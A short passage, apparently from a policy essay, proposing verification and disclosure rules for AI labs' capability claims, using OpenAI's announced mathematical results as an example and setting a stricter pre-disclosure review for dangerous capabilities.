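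Under these rules, OpenAI could still have announced its mathematical results on 21 September, but it would have had to say which problems the model had solved. The papers would have met the 30-day limit. By 21 October, OpenAI would also have had to publish the prompts and costs for the results it had claimed and move the papers to a repository it didn't control.

Dangerous capabilities are the only ones for which an outside body should see the evidence before the public hears the claim. If the danger is real, defenders need a warning they can trust, and they can't safely check the claim themselves. If the lab has exaggerated, companies may waste money on emergency work. In an emergency, the lab should warn the people at risk immediately, and the outside body's statement should follow within days. This rule would add to the risk reports that some laws already require and would also cover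 unreleased models.
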